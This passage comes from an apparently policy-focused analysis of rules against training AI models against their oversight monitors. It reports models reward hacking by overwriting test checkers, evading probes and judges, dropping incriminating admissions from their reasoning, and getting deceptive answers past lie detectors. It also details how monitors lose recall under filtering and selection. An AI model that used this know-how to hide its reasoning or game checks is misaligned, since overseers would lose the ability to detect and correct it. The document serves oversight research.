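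During training, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text that the new model had written. The score therefore depended only on the text, so a change in the new model's activations could not raise it without changing the text. After training, they ran the reward probes on the new model's own activations instead, and corrections succeeded about as often, though they checked this in only one run. The probes that detect hallucinations were never part of the reward. On the trained model, 85–88% of their flags were correct, and they caught 56–61% of the hallucinations.

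Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the desired behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes. They accept that further optimization might change this. Their evidence also concerns false statements, which a grader with a search engine can check, unlike whether a model is hiding its intentions.

### The LeetCode study

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda compared several monitors on the same tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model run without a chain of thought, on LeetCode programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the function that checked its answers. The model found the loophole within about 100 training steps, without any hint that cheating was possible, and went on to cheat on 79% of the test problems.

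The researchers then subtracted a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct solution, whenever a monitor flagged an attempt. A penalty based on a probe removed the cheating in all three runs, although the probe classified only about 80% of attempts correctly. For comparison, they made a monitor with 90% accuracy by flipping one in ten of the true labels at random. With it, one of three runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. They suggest that the less accurate probe may have done better because it detected early signs of cheating.

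A minority of runs also showed signs of evasion. Across all the interventions, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training in runs where the model learned to cheat, and changed little or rose in the other runs. The researchers considered the number of runs too small for a firm conclusion.

The results looked worse when Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the work on a larger scale in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used ten runs per condition, trained for twice as long and added tasks in medical advice and biography writing. In the programming tasks, models trained with an ordinary probe or judge penalty still learned to cheat in most runs. One likely reason is that the researchers had fitted the 2025 probe to cheating on the same kind of problem, whereas they fitted the standard probe in the new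 study to other data.

A monitor can be accurate before training and still fail because of how the rewards are set. In the new programming tasks, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, so a successful cheat earned 3.5. A 3-point penalty on the 90% of cheats that the monitor caught reduced the average reward for cheating to 0.8. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, after allowing for failures and false alarms. With these numbers, cheating earns more than honest work again once the model finds a cheat that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time.

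Wong and colleagues tested monitors whose mistakes were random, so that the model had no pattern to exploit. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors did as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate before training. A drafter therefore can't treat high accuracy on a test set as proof that a monitor is safe to train against.

The study also found that the activations changed, which the policy-gradient argument might seem to rule out. The researchers ran the same text through the original and trained models. With the standard probe penalty, the probe's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was on average 0.24 lower for the trained models. The models first learned cheats that the probe already misjudged. Their activations shifted later, after cheating had become common.

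This is consistent with the mathematics. The same weights produce both the attempts and the activations, so an update that makes some attempts more likely also shifts the activations. That shift can lower the probe's score without any gradient through the probe. But the two groups disagree about whether the penalty causes the shift. Taufeeque and colleagues saw deception probes lose accuracy during ordinary reinforcement learning too, and found that adding a probe penalty did not make the shift larger. Wong and colleagues found that the shift grew with the monitor's share of the reward, but the correlation was weak, at 0.24 in magnitude.

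The most troubling runs for an inspector are those where the behaviour looked good. When the researchers fitted a probe to cheating from three earlier training runs, it suppressed cheating both when they repeated those runs and when they trained on the data in a new order. Its scores didn't shift in the repeated runs, but they fell by 0.32 in the runs with the new order, more than with the standard probe. The probe was becoming less sensitive to cheating in those runs, but the developer would have seen a model that mostly solved its problems honestly.

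Penalties based on a judge, a language model that reads the answer, also reduced the accuracy of other judges. In the three runs that the researchers examined, the accuracy of the judge in the reward dropped by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in training dropped by 30–34%. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have remained accurate.

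More sensitive monitors, easier problems and a more capable judge helped in the other tasks. In medical advice, these changes reduced the model's tendency to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biography writing, the improved judge suppressed invented facts, but the improved probe reduced them only slightly. No method eliminated the cheating without some loss of performance.

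### Why the results differ

One proposed explanation is that a monitor in the reward works when training can easily find an honest answer that also earns a high reward. Suppose one of the two failures in the batch of four attempts had been an honest success, so that the rewards were 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each success would have an advantage of +0.25. Once the monitor removes the first cheat's reward, the mean falls to 0.5, and the honest solution and the unflagged cheat each have an advantage of +0.5. The penalty therefore doubles the push towards both honesty and evasion. In the original batch, the model had no honest success to learn from, so the whole positive push went to the unflagged cheat.

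The difficulty of the task determines how often each kind of batch occurs. On the hardest programming set that Wong and colleagues used, each attempt initially had a 20% chance of an honest success, so 41% of batches of four would contain no honest successes. On the easiest set, the chance was 49%, and 7% of batches would contain none. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where cheating began about 70 steps later. With a monitor, models also cheated less when the problems were easier.

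Goodfire's task is at the favourable end, since a model can earn the reward honestly by stating the facts it knows and admitting ignorance about the rest. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) is at the other end. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe failed to detect, so an honest model could not earn the reward. The models learned to evade some probes. About 30% of the effect remained when the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, so part of the evasion came from changes in the activations. OpenAI's coding tasks fall between the two, because the agent could fix the code honestly but editing a test was easier.

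The kind of monitor may instead explain the difference in results. OpenAI's experiment penalised the chain of thought, while the best results came mostly from monitors that read activations. After training against one probe, a developer can fit another to different data or a different layer. But if signs of cheating no longer appear in the written reasoning, a monitor that reads only that reasoning can't recover them. The kind of monitor can't explain every result either, because ordinary probe penalties failed in most of the later LeetCode runs. The evidence on task difficulty is also mainly about how often models cheat, and less about whether an inspector would still catch those that do.

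### What the clause has to cover

The wording that worked best for loss functions, "differentiates through the monitor or anything derived from it", covers none of these practices. It would permit even OpenAI's experiment, the best-known case of obfuscation.

The clause should forbid using the monitor's score, or anything computed from it, to set how strongly training reinforces or discourages an attempt. Adding the words "subtracts the monitor's score from the reward" would still leave the clause too narrow. The LeetCode researchers subtracted a penalty, but OpenAI's researchers made the reward conditional on the monitor not flagging the attempt, and Goodfire's multiplied a probe's score by other ratings. A developer could also leave the rewards unchanged and directly change the advantage of a flagged attempt, which has the same effect on the weights.

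A clause on rewards, like one on loss functions, also has to cover copies of the monitor. Goodfire's reward probes learned from Gemini's judgements, so the reward code contained the probes but not Gemini. If an inspector had relied on that Gemini grader, the developer would have been training against a copy of the inspector's tool. An inspector who searched the reward code for the tool's name would find nothing, so the clause should cover any model or probe that the developer has fitted to the monitor's verdicts.

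A clause that covered every reward containing a monitor's score would be too broad. It would forbid Goodfire's method, the HACKTRACE penalty and the high-penalty training that gave Taufeeque and colleagues honest models. It would also still be difficult to separate monitors from ordinary graders. In the medical tasks, Wong and colleagues used Qwen3 235B to decide whether an answer agreed with a physician's, and that decision was the task reward. They also used the same model, with a different prompt, to look for cheating. A rule that identifies monitors by the underlying model would treat both uses alike, though only the second checks for misbehaviour.

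A cap on λ looks no better here than it did for loss functions. Taufeeque and colleagues got more honest models from larger penalties, and Wong and colleagues found that small penalties failed to stop the cheating at all. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only incorrect answers. The amount of pressure also depends on the length of training, which a cap on λ does not limit. In OpenAI's experiment, the agent improved early in training and obfuscated later under the same reward rule.

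Limiting the clause to audit monitors would keep most of the useful methods permitted, but a model can learn to evade a monitor it was never trained against, as happened with the three additional judges. A clause that protected only the inspector's own judge would have allowed those training runs, even if the inspector had been using one of the three.

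## Accidental grading of a model's reasoning

A developer can put pressure on a model's reasoning without intending to and without using a monitor. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly let graders see the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. These graders are language models that read the record of an attempt at a task and give it a score, which feeds into the reward. The case raises the questions of whether a ban should depend on what the developer intended and whether it should ignore small amounts of pressure.

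### What OpenAI found and tested

OpenAI found the fault after it built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically and scanned its past training runs. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which assessed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). According to the review, the affected graders scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. The fault also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

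OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. It compared a grader that saw the reasoning with one that didn't, and then compared two graders that didn't see it but had slightly different prompts. The first pair agreed about as often as the second, so seeing the reasoning had no measurably larger effect than a small change to the prompt.

OpenAI then examined the models and found that its monitorability score, from its earlier paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

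Finally, OpenAI ran several experiments to see how much pressure it takes to change a chain of thought. The amounts of training it tried did not change the properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to pressure than the accident had in any released model.

### What Redwood Research accepted and doubted

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news alone would have caused, and had no major objection to how OpenAI measures monitorability. Given the test results, a large effect on the reasoning is unlikely.

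They could not rule out a small effect on rare kinds of reasoning. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected graders scored, and the graders marked it down each time. Out of a million attempts, 15,000 would go to those graders, and 15 of those would mention the wish. (The review puts this share at 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) Scoring on the other 985,000 attempts would neither reward nor punish mentioning it, so nothing would offset the 15 penalties. Over a long enough run, the model might stop mentioning the wish while still having it. Its monitorability score would stay the same, because the rest of its reasoning would not have changed.

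The comparison of graders isn't precise enough to rule this out. If two graders with different prompts disagree 3% of the time, nobody would notice an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Redwood Research suggested a better measure: the average difference between scores with and without the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of rewards during training. OpenAI's experiments on dose don't rule it out either, since a model might lose rare admissions much faster than it changes its tone.

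The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed admissions of this kind. If it had, a monitor that watches for harmful actions would probably still work about as well, because the model would still tend to reveal a damaging plan while carrying it out. The suppression would be a bigger problem for an inspector trying to learn whether the model has bad goals.

Outsiders could not check some of OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also withheld the scale of the reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication. The reviewer found the post very reasonable if the missing information supported OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed OpenAI had picked its evidence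 to reassure people.

### The same fault at Anthropic

Anthropic had said publicly that it avoided training on the chain of thought, and in December 2025 it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did so (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the reasoning was passed to preference models. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

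Before it reviewed OpenAI's case, Redwood Research had criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which described two earlier exposures. One was a separate technical error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning. The post also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Outside observers who followed the question closely had therefore not noticed OpenAI's exposure.

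Anthropic revised its figures in its August 2026 Risk Report, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The share for Mythos Preview fell to 5.1%, perhaps partly because the new figures count only leaked episodes that Anthropic trained on. The report also listed more models. Anthropic conceded that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

The size of each share affects how easily an error can be detected as well as how much harm it does. Redwood Research argued that reading 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have exposed the 8% error. The table extends that calculation to the other disclosed shares, assuming that the samples are independent and that the reader recognises every leak.

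| Model | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples include a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

If the rate is 0.01%, as in the smaller Opus 4.6 error, the chance is 1%, and an inspector would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

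It is unclear whether the exposure harmed Mythos Preview. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the August report says the leaks substantially damaged monitorability, although Anthropic saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, which could explain some or all of the rise in the success rate. A rerun without the leak, like OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant, would have been better evidence.

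### Whether a quality grader is a monitor

For an inspector's purposes, a grader that scores how well a model did its task is not a monitor, because it gives no verdict on misbehaviour. A clause that forbids rewarding a model based on a monitor's verdict would therefore permit all of OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning.

A grader that reads a model's reasoning can do the same damage as training against a monitor. Suppose a model reasons that it doesn't know the answer and will make one up. A grader that reads this may give a lower score than one that sees only the confident answer. The model can then score higher by leaving the admission out of its reasoning, which deprives a CoT monitor of evidence that the answer was made up.

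The alternative is to forbid showing the monitored signal to any grader, as OpenAI's September 2026 guideline does for the chain of thought. This would cover accidental grading regardless of what the grader was checking for.

A ban on exposure can also catch harmless code. A short program that deletes the reasoning and passes on the final answer has to read the reasoning first. What the rule should prevent is a reward that depends on the reasoning. Let x be the task, c the reasoning and a everything else that the model wrote or did. The reward R is independent of the reasoning if

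R(x, c, a) = R(x, c′, a)

for any other reasoning c′. Redwood Research proposed a test that amounts to checking this equation: take random attempts, change only the reasoning and see whether the reward changes by more than the grader's normal variation. The program that deletes the reasoning would pass.

However, dependence would be a poor basis for the whole clause because it can be too weak to measure and still matter over a long run, which was the main doubt about OpenAI's evidence. A drafter could instead forbid exposing the reasoning to the grader and exempt code that only removes the reasoning before grading. The equation would then help show how serious an exposure had been.

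The clause would also have to define reasoning by where the model writes it. Mythos Preview occasionally produced text resembling its private reasoning in its output for users, which graders are supposed to see. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that this kind of mixing had done more than accidental grading to make Claude models reveal less of their thinking. A ban on showing graders the reasoning field would not prevent such mixing.

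A ban on exposing activations to any grader would be much broader than the same ban for the chain of thought. It would prohibit every reward based on a probe, including Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations, even if no inspector used a similar probe. The case for protecting the whole signal is therefore stronger for the chain of thought, which graders usually don't need.

### Whether a small amount is harmless

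The simplest limit would be a maximum share of exposed attempts. Anthropic already has such a target. Its new controls are meant to reduce leaks to below 0.1% of episodes, according to an August 2026 report by Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news. That is an engineering goal, and Anthropic has not shown that 0.1% is safe.

A share says little about the total pressure. In Redwood Research's rough model, the pressure on the reasoning is proportional to

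N × s × e

where N is the amount of training, s the share exposed and e how far the reasoning moves the reward, compared with the reward's normal variation. The reviewer guessed that the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have used ten trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). With s at 1.5% and e at 1%, the product is 1.5 billion tokens. The effect would be like training on 1.5 billion tokens with a reward that depended entirely on the reasoning. The reviewer thought it plausible that this exceeds the training in almost all the research on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

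Under this model, a developer that cut the exposed share from 1.5% to 0.1% but trained fifteen times as long would apply the same pressure. A limit on the product would be better in principle, but OpenAI keeps N confidential and could not distinguish e from zero. The formula is also only an approximation, which theory predicts for small training steps and a simple form of policy gradient. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against it, but said the companies' own training teams probably know much more.

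The formula also leaves out the timing of the exposure. Redwood Research thought that even the smaller Opus 4.6 error might have affected behaviour, because it came near the end of training. A limit for each run also doesn't account for what a model inherits from earlier models. Anthropic began training Mythos Preview's reasoning on transcripts from earlier Claude models, and models further back in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

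The two companies' results don't establish a threshold between the 1.5% exposure that left GPT-5.4 Thinking's score unchanged and the 5.1% that may have harmed Mythos Preview. The companies used different graders, training runs and tests, and neither varied the share while holding the rest fixed. OpenAI's experiments support only the narrower claim that certain amounts of pressure left certain properties of the reasoning unchanged. The present evidence doesn't support a numerical legal limit below which exposure is harmless, but legislators could still use a number to set how thoroughly a developer has to retest a model after an exposure.

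### Three rules applied to OpenAI's case

Under strict liability, a developer breaks the rule whenever a grader sees the model's reasoning, whether or not anyone knew. OpenAI would have broken it the first time this happened. Depending on the penalty, it might have had to pay a fine, or to withdraw or retrain both models. Strict liability gives developers a reason to prevent exposure, which needn't take much work. Redwood Research estimated that Anthropic could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks.

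OpenAI learned of its breach only because it checked for one, and Anthropic found more leaks each time it looked. If every discovery could force a company to withdraw a model, its safest course would be to stop scanning old training runs. Strict liability would therefore need either mandatory scans or a much lighter penalty for companies that report themselves.

A rule against knowingly exposing a model's reasoning to grading would have required nothing of OpenAI until the scan found the fault. OpenAI would then have had to stop any ongoing exposure, but it could have left the trained models as they were and told nobody. It can also be unclear what counts as knowledge. With Opus 4, people at Anthropic may have known that the oversight had access to the reasoning without the company having decided that this was wrong. The clause should therefore require only that the developer knew of the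 exposure, not that it considered the exposure wrong.

A negligence standard would also cover errors the developer should have known about. After the smaller error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic knew that reasoning could leak to its graders, yet the larger error still affected Mythos Preview. Redwood Research thought that a few person-hours should have been enough to notice the larger error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's failure to check therefore looks negligent, even though it did not want to train on the reasoning. OpenAI's case is harder to judge without knowing how long the fault lasted and what checks were in place.

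The third rule is a duty to detect, report and retest. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily when it scanned its past runs, published the result and tested the affected models. The duty could also have required it to rerun part of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, or to look directly for lost admissions. OpenAI has open-sourced some of its monitorability tests, so outsiders could repeat part of the retest. However, an unchanged score on those tests would not settle whether rare admissions had been lost. An inspector bound to secrecy could have examined information that Redwood Research could not, including the scale of training and the staff's reasons for thinking the power-seeking scenario unlikely.

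On its own, this duty would let a developer keep exposing the reasoning as long as it filed reports. It works better with a ban on knowing exposure and a rule that makes failure to scan a breach. OpenAI's accident would then have been lawful as long as OpenAI reported it, retested, and did not let the exposure continue after the scan. Developers would also have to keep reporting, since Anthropic's April disclosure was out of date by August.

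## Filtering, best-of-n and rejection sampling

A monitor can shape a model even if its score never enters the loss or the reward, because the developer can use it to choose which of the model's samples to keep. Filtering removes the samples that fail the monitor from a large, finished collection. Rejection sampling draws answers to a prompt until one passes, and best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the best score. All three methods put selection pressure on anything the developer builds from the kept samples.

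The developer may train a model on those samples, either directly or as the preferred answers in preference pairs, and may then repeat the cycle with the new model. Or the developer may only serve the samples to users, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 episodes (complete attempts at a task), and the model misbehaved in 10% of them. The monitor flags 95% of the bad episodes and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

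| | Before filtering | Flagged and removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Good episodes | 900,000 | 45,000 | 855,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 140,000 | 860,000 |

Filtering cuts the share of bad episodes from 10% to 0.58%. But the monitor missed all 5,000 bad episodes that remain, so an inspector who runs the same monitor on the filtered data will find nothing wrong.

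Having people check the flagged episodes doesn't solve this. If reviewers restore the 45,000 good ones, the developer keeps 905,000 episodes, including the same 5,000 bad ones, because nobody checked the episodes the monitor passed. Reviewing a random sample of those would be more useful. In a sample of 10,000, reviewers would expect to find about 58 bad episodes, enough to estimate how many the monitor missed and to see what they had in common.

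### Training on the remainder

Suppose the developer trains a model on the 860,000 episodes, and it learns to reproduce them exactly. It then misbehaves in about 5,800 of 1,000,000 new episodes. How many of these the monitor catches depends on why it missed the first 5,000.

If the misses were random, as when a language model gives different verdicts on the same text, the monitor catches 95% again and a second filter leaves about 290 bad episodes. But if the monitor missed the first 5,000 because of something in the episodes, such as reasoning that never mentions the cheat, the new model's bad episodes have the same feature. The monitor's recall then falls from 95% to zero, so a second filter removes none of them. Real monitors probably make both kinds of mistake. A real model may also generalise from the many good examples and misbehave at a lower rate than in its training data.

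Repeated rounds become more dangerous if the developer also selects for success. Suppose the bad episodes are cheats that always pass the tests, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time in every round. The developer keeps only successful attempts that the monitor does not flag. The first round leaves 171,000 honest successes and 5,000 cheats. If the monitor's misses are systematic, it flags nothing in later rounds. Each later round then multiplies the odds of a cheat by five, because a cheat is five times as likely to succeed as an honest attempt.

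| Round | Cheats in the kept data, no monitor | Cheats in the kept data, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 74% | 13% |
| 3 | 93% | 42% |
| 4 | 99% | 79% |

The monitor delays the spread of cheating by about two rounds, but it does not detect the cheating that spreads. In practice, honest success rates usually rise with training, which would slow the spread.

Even a filter that removed every bad sample might not stop a model from learning to cheat. *Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that shows no sign of the trait. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* warns that a student model might inherit some of its teacher's tendency to cheat through such data, particularly if both started from the same base model. Training a model on its own filtered samples meets that condition.

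### Measuring the pressure

Filtering has a natural measure of pressure, the KL divergence between the samples before and after selection.

Let p(y) be the probability of a sample y before filtering, and a the share of samples that pass. The filter removes the failures, and every remaining sample becomes 1/a times as likely, so its new probability is q(y) = p(y)/a. The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the new distribution. That ratio is 1/a for every kept sample, so

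KL = ln(1/a) = −ln a

In the example, a is 0.86. Each kept episode becomes 1.16 times as likely, and the distribution moves by 0.15 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

For best-of-n, give each answer a rank u, the share of the model's answers that score no better. If scores never tie, the rank of one random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank with density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

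∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 2.50 for n = 32.

Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n tries. In one of their examples, a model has only two possible answers, which are equally likely, and one scores higher. The divergence then never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

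Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derived the same bound under more realistic assumptions, which allow different answers to receive the same score. Mroueh rewrote the scores as functions of simple random variables whose divergence is easy to calculate. The bound then follows from the data processing inequality, by which applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them.

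The bound can be far above the true value when a monitor only passes or fails samples. If 86% of samples pass and the developer picks at random among the passing answers, best-of-4 moves the distribution by 0.148 nats, while the bound is 0.64. Drawing more answers raises the figure toward 0.15, the value for filtering, but never above it. A rule that set its limit using n alone would therefore overstate the pressure from selecting answers with a pass/fail monitor.

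### Why nats don't predict lost monitorability

The KL divergence measures how far filtering moves the distribution of episodes, but not in which direction. Three filters could each keep 860,000 of the same million episodes, which moves the distribution by 0.15 nats, yet remove different episodes. One removes all 100,000 bad episodes and 40,000 good ones. Another leaves 5,000 bad episodes, as in the example. A third rejects episodes for a feature of the text unrelated to behaviour, so 10% of the remaining episodes are still bad.

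Human review of the flagged episodes reduces this measure of pressure by a third, to 0.10 nats, because the developer discards fewer samples. But the model still trains on the same 5,000 episodes that the monitor missed.

Small shifts can also remove the evidence an inspector needs. If a model admits to a bad motive in 0.1% of its reasoning samples and a filter removes all those samples, the distribution moves by only 0.001 nats, but no such admission remains in the training data. Redwood Research raised the same difficulty about rare admissions in OpenAI's accidental grading.

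Mroueh's results concern the score itself. If the original scores have thin tails, so that extreme values are rare, selection can raise the average score by at most

√(2σ² × KL)

where σ measures the spread of the scores. For best-of-32, that is about 2.2σ. The bound limits how much better the samples can look to the monitor, but not how much of the improvement is real. Mroueh recounts experiments in which a learned reward kept rising as a model moved away from the original, while the human preference it was supposed to predict got worse.

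A per-sample figure also doesn't account for repeated rounds of selection and training. Best-of-32 can make any answer at most 32 times as likely. If a developer trains a model to match the selected answers and repeats the process, the limit after four rounds is 32⁴, or about a million. An evasive answer that the original model almost never produced could then become common. A regulator would have to add up the pressure across rounds, and the total would still be only an upper limit on how much the model had changed.

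### Experiments on filtered training data

Filtering can reduce misbehaviour in practice. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies models that exploit a hidden hint or guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, then write plausible reasoning for it. For each answer, the detector computes the gradient that would make the model more likely to write that answer, compresses it into a short list of numbers, and sorts these lists into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contains the cheating.

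The detector's F1 score, which combines recall with the accuracy of its flags, was about 80% on the code and logic tasks. A CoT monitor scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own answers, using the detector to choose which ones. The resulting model cheated less and did better on the real task, which narrowed the gap between it and a model trained without the loophole.

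An inspector can't tell from the behavioural gain whether the detector would catch the cheating that remains after filtering. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because the detector became less accurate once more than 90% of the answers were cheats. Its clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. Filtered data has the opposite imbalance, with very few cheats, and might cause the same problem.

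In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to label preference pairs. Their dataset contains about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. They fitted a probe to 5% of the data and used it to label the rest. The simulated reviewers preferred the truth to a lie that the probe caught, but preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, so the labels rewarded lies that the probe missed.

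When Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO, fewer than 25% of its answers were deceptive at realistic levels of probe recall. Deception rose gradually as recall fell. They suggest DPO did well because the pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the model couldn't try its own lies and learn which ones got past the probe. When they instead used the labels to build a reward for reinforcement learning, more than 85% of answers were deceptive once recall fell below about 70–75%, unless a strong KL penalty kept the model close to the original.

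This supports treating a single pass over existing data as less dangerous than repeated sampling from the model in training. But Cundy and Gleave studied one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they expect larger models to learn evasion from fewer examples. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity study is another reason for caution, because its largest loss of detection came from a DPO run.

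Developers can also filter during reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues tried dropping flagged attempts from each batch instead of penalising them, which they call *screening*. In the earlier batch of four attempts, with a flagged cheat, an unflagged cheat and two failures, dropping the flagged cheat leaves rewards of 1, 0 and 0. With the mean recalculated, the unflagged cheat has an advantage of +0.67, which is more than the +0.5 without a monitor and slightly less than the +0.75 with the penalty. Training neither encourages nor discourages the flagged cheat.

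Screening with a probe prevented the shift in activations that accompanied penalties, but models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had misjudged from the start. Screening with language-model judges did not help. Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties for probes, although screening made results slightly worse in biography writing.

In these results, screening appears to preserve the activations that a probe reads, but it makes the probe's existing blind spots more important to an inspector, because the remaining cheats are the ones the probe misses.

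Even filtering on the true labels can produce a model that sometimes cheats. In the smaller LeetCode experiment of 2025, the researchers dropped every successful cheat, and the trained models still cheated on 0.9% of the test problems, compared with almost none under a penalty. The filter had kept test-tampering attempts that didn't count as successful cheats, and these became more common. Filtering too much caused a different failure. In one run, a probe flagged more than half of the attempts, so the cheats it missed made up a growing share of each batch, and cheating became dominant.

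### OpenAI's rejection sampling

OpenAI's 2025 experiment on coding agents, known mainly for its reward penalty, also tested rejection sampling with up to 32 samples. The monitor eventually caught almost all of the ordinary agent's cheating, so rejecting flagged attempts can remove most of it, as long as the agent produces some honest attempts. The monitor flagged almost none of the attempts by the agent trained against it, so drawing more samples could not filter out that agent's cheating.

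Baker and colleagues cautioned that reinforcement learning need not reach the same distribution as rejection sampling, even with the same monitor. Part of the reason is that rejection sampling can only choose among attempts the existing model makes, and it keeps those that pass in their original proportions. If the model makes ten honest attempts that pass for every unflagged cheat, the accepted attempts will have the same ratio.

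An idealised form of reinforcement learning would preserve the ratio too. Suppose it maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy is then

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model and r the reward. If all passing attempts earn the same reward, they all gain the same factor, so honest attempts and unflagged cheats stay at ten to one. As β approaches zero, failures disappear and the result becomes identical to rejection sampling.

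Without a KL penalty, the reward alone no longer determines the ratio of honest solutions to undetected cheating. A model that always solves the task honestly and one that always cheats undetected both earn the maximum reward. Which of these two outcomes training moves toward depends on what the model tries early on and what it finds easiest to learn. Each update also changes what the model tries next, so a rare form of evasion can become common. Success with rejection sampling is therefore weak evidence that training on the same monitor would be safe.

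### Serving filtered answers without training

If a developer only filters what users see, the model can't learn from the monitor's verdicts. The monitor's recall on the model's answers therefore stays the same, and the inspector can still examine an unaltered model. This is the main reason for a ban to permit deployment filters.

The filter can still mislead an inspector who examines only the answers that reached users, because the monitor has already passed all of them. Best-of-n creates a similar problem with scores. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected answer beats a fresh one from the same model in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons, which is 80% for n = 4. Good scores on served answers might therefore mostly reflect the selection. Inspectors need access to the model's answers before filtering and the monitor's verdicts on them.

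Retries can also make a filter much less protective. Suppose the 10% of episodes that are bad come from 100,000 tasks on which the model always misbehaves, and the monitor misses 5% of attempts at random. With one attempt per task, 5,000 bad answers reach users. If the developer allows up to 32 attempts, the chance that a bad answer gets through on each of these tasks rises to 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, so about 81,000 reach users. The developer could avoid this by refusing to answer after the first flag, but that would leave more tasks undone.

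The formulas for rejection sampling assume independent attempts. If the software gives the model the monitor's reason for rejecting an attempt, the model can adjust the next one without any change to its weights. That adjustment ends with the conversation unless the developer stores it, for example in notes the model reads later. A deployment exemption should therefore cover discarding an answer, but not passing the audit monitor's verdict back to the model.

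### Ordinary hygiene or prohibited pressure

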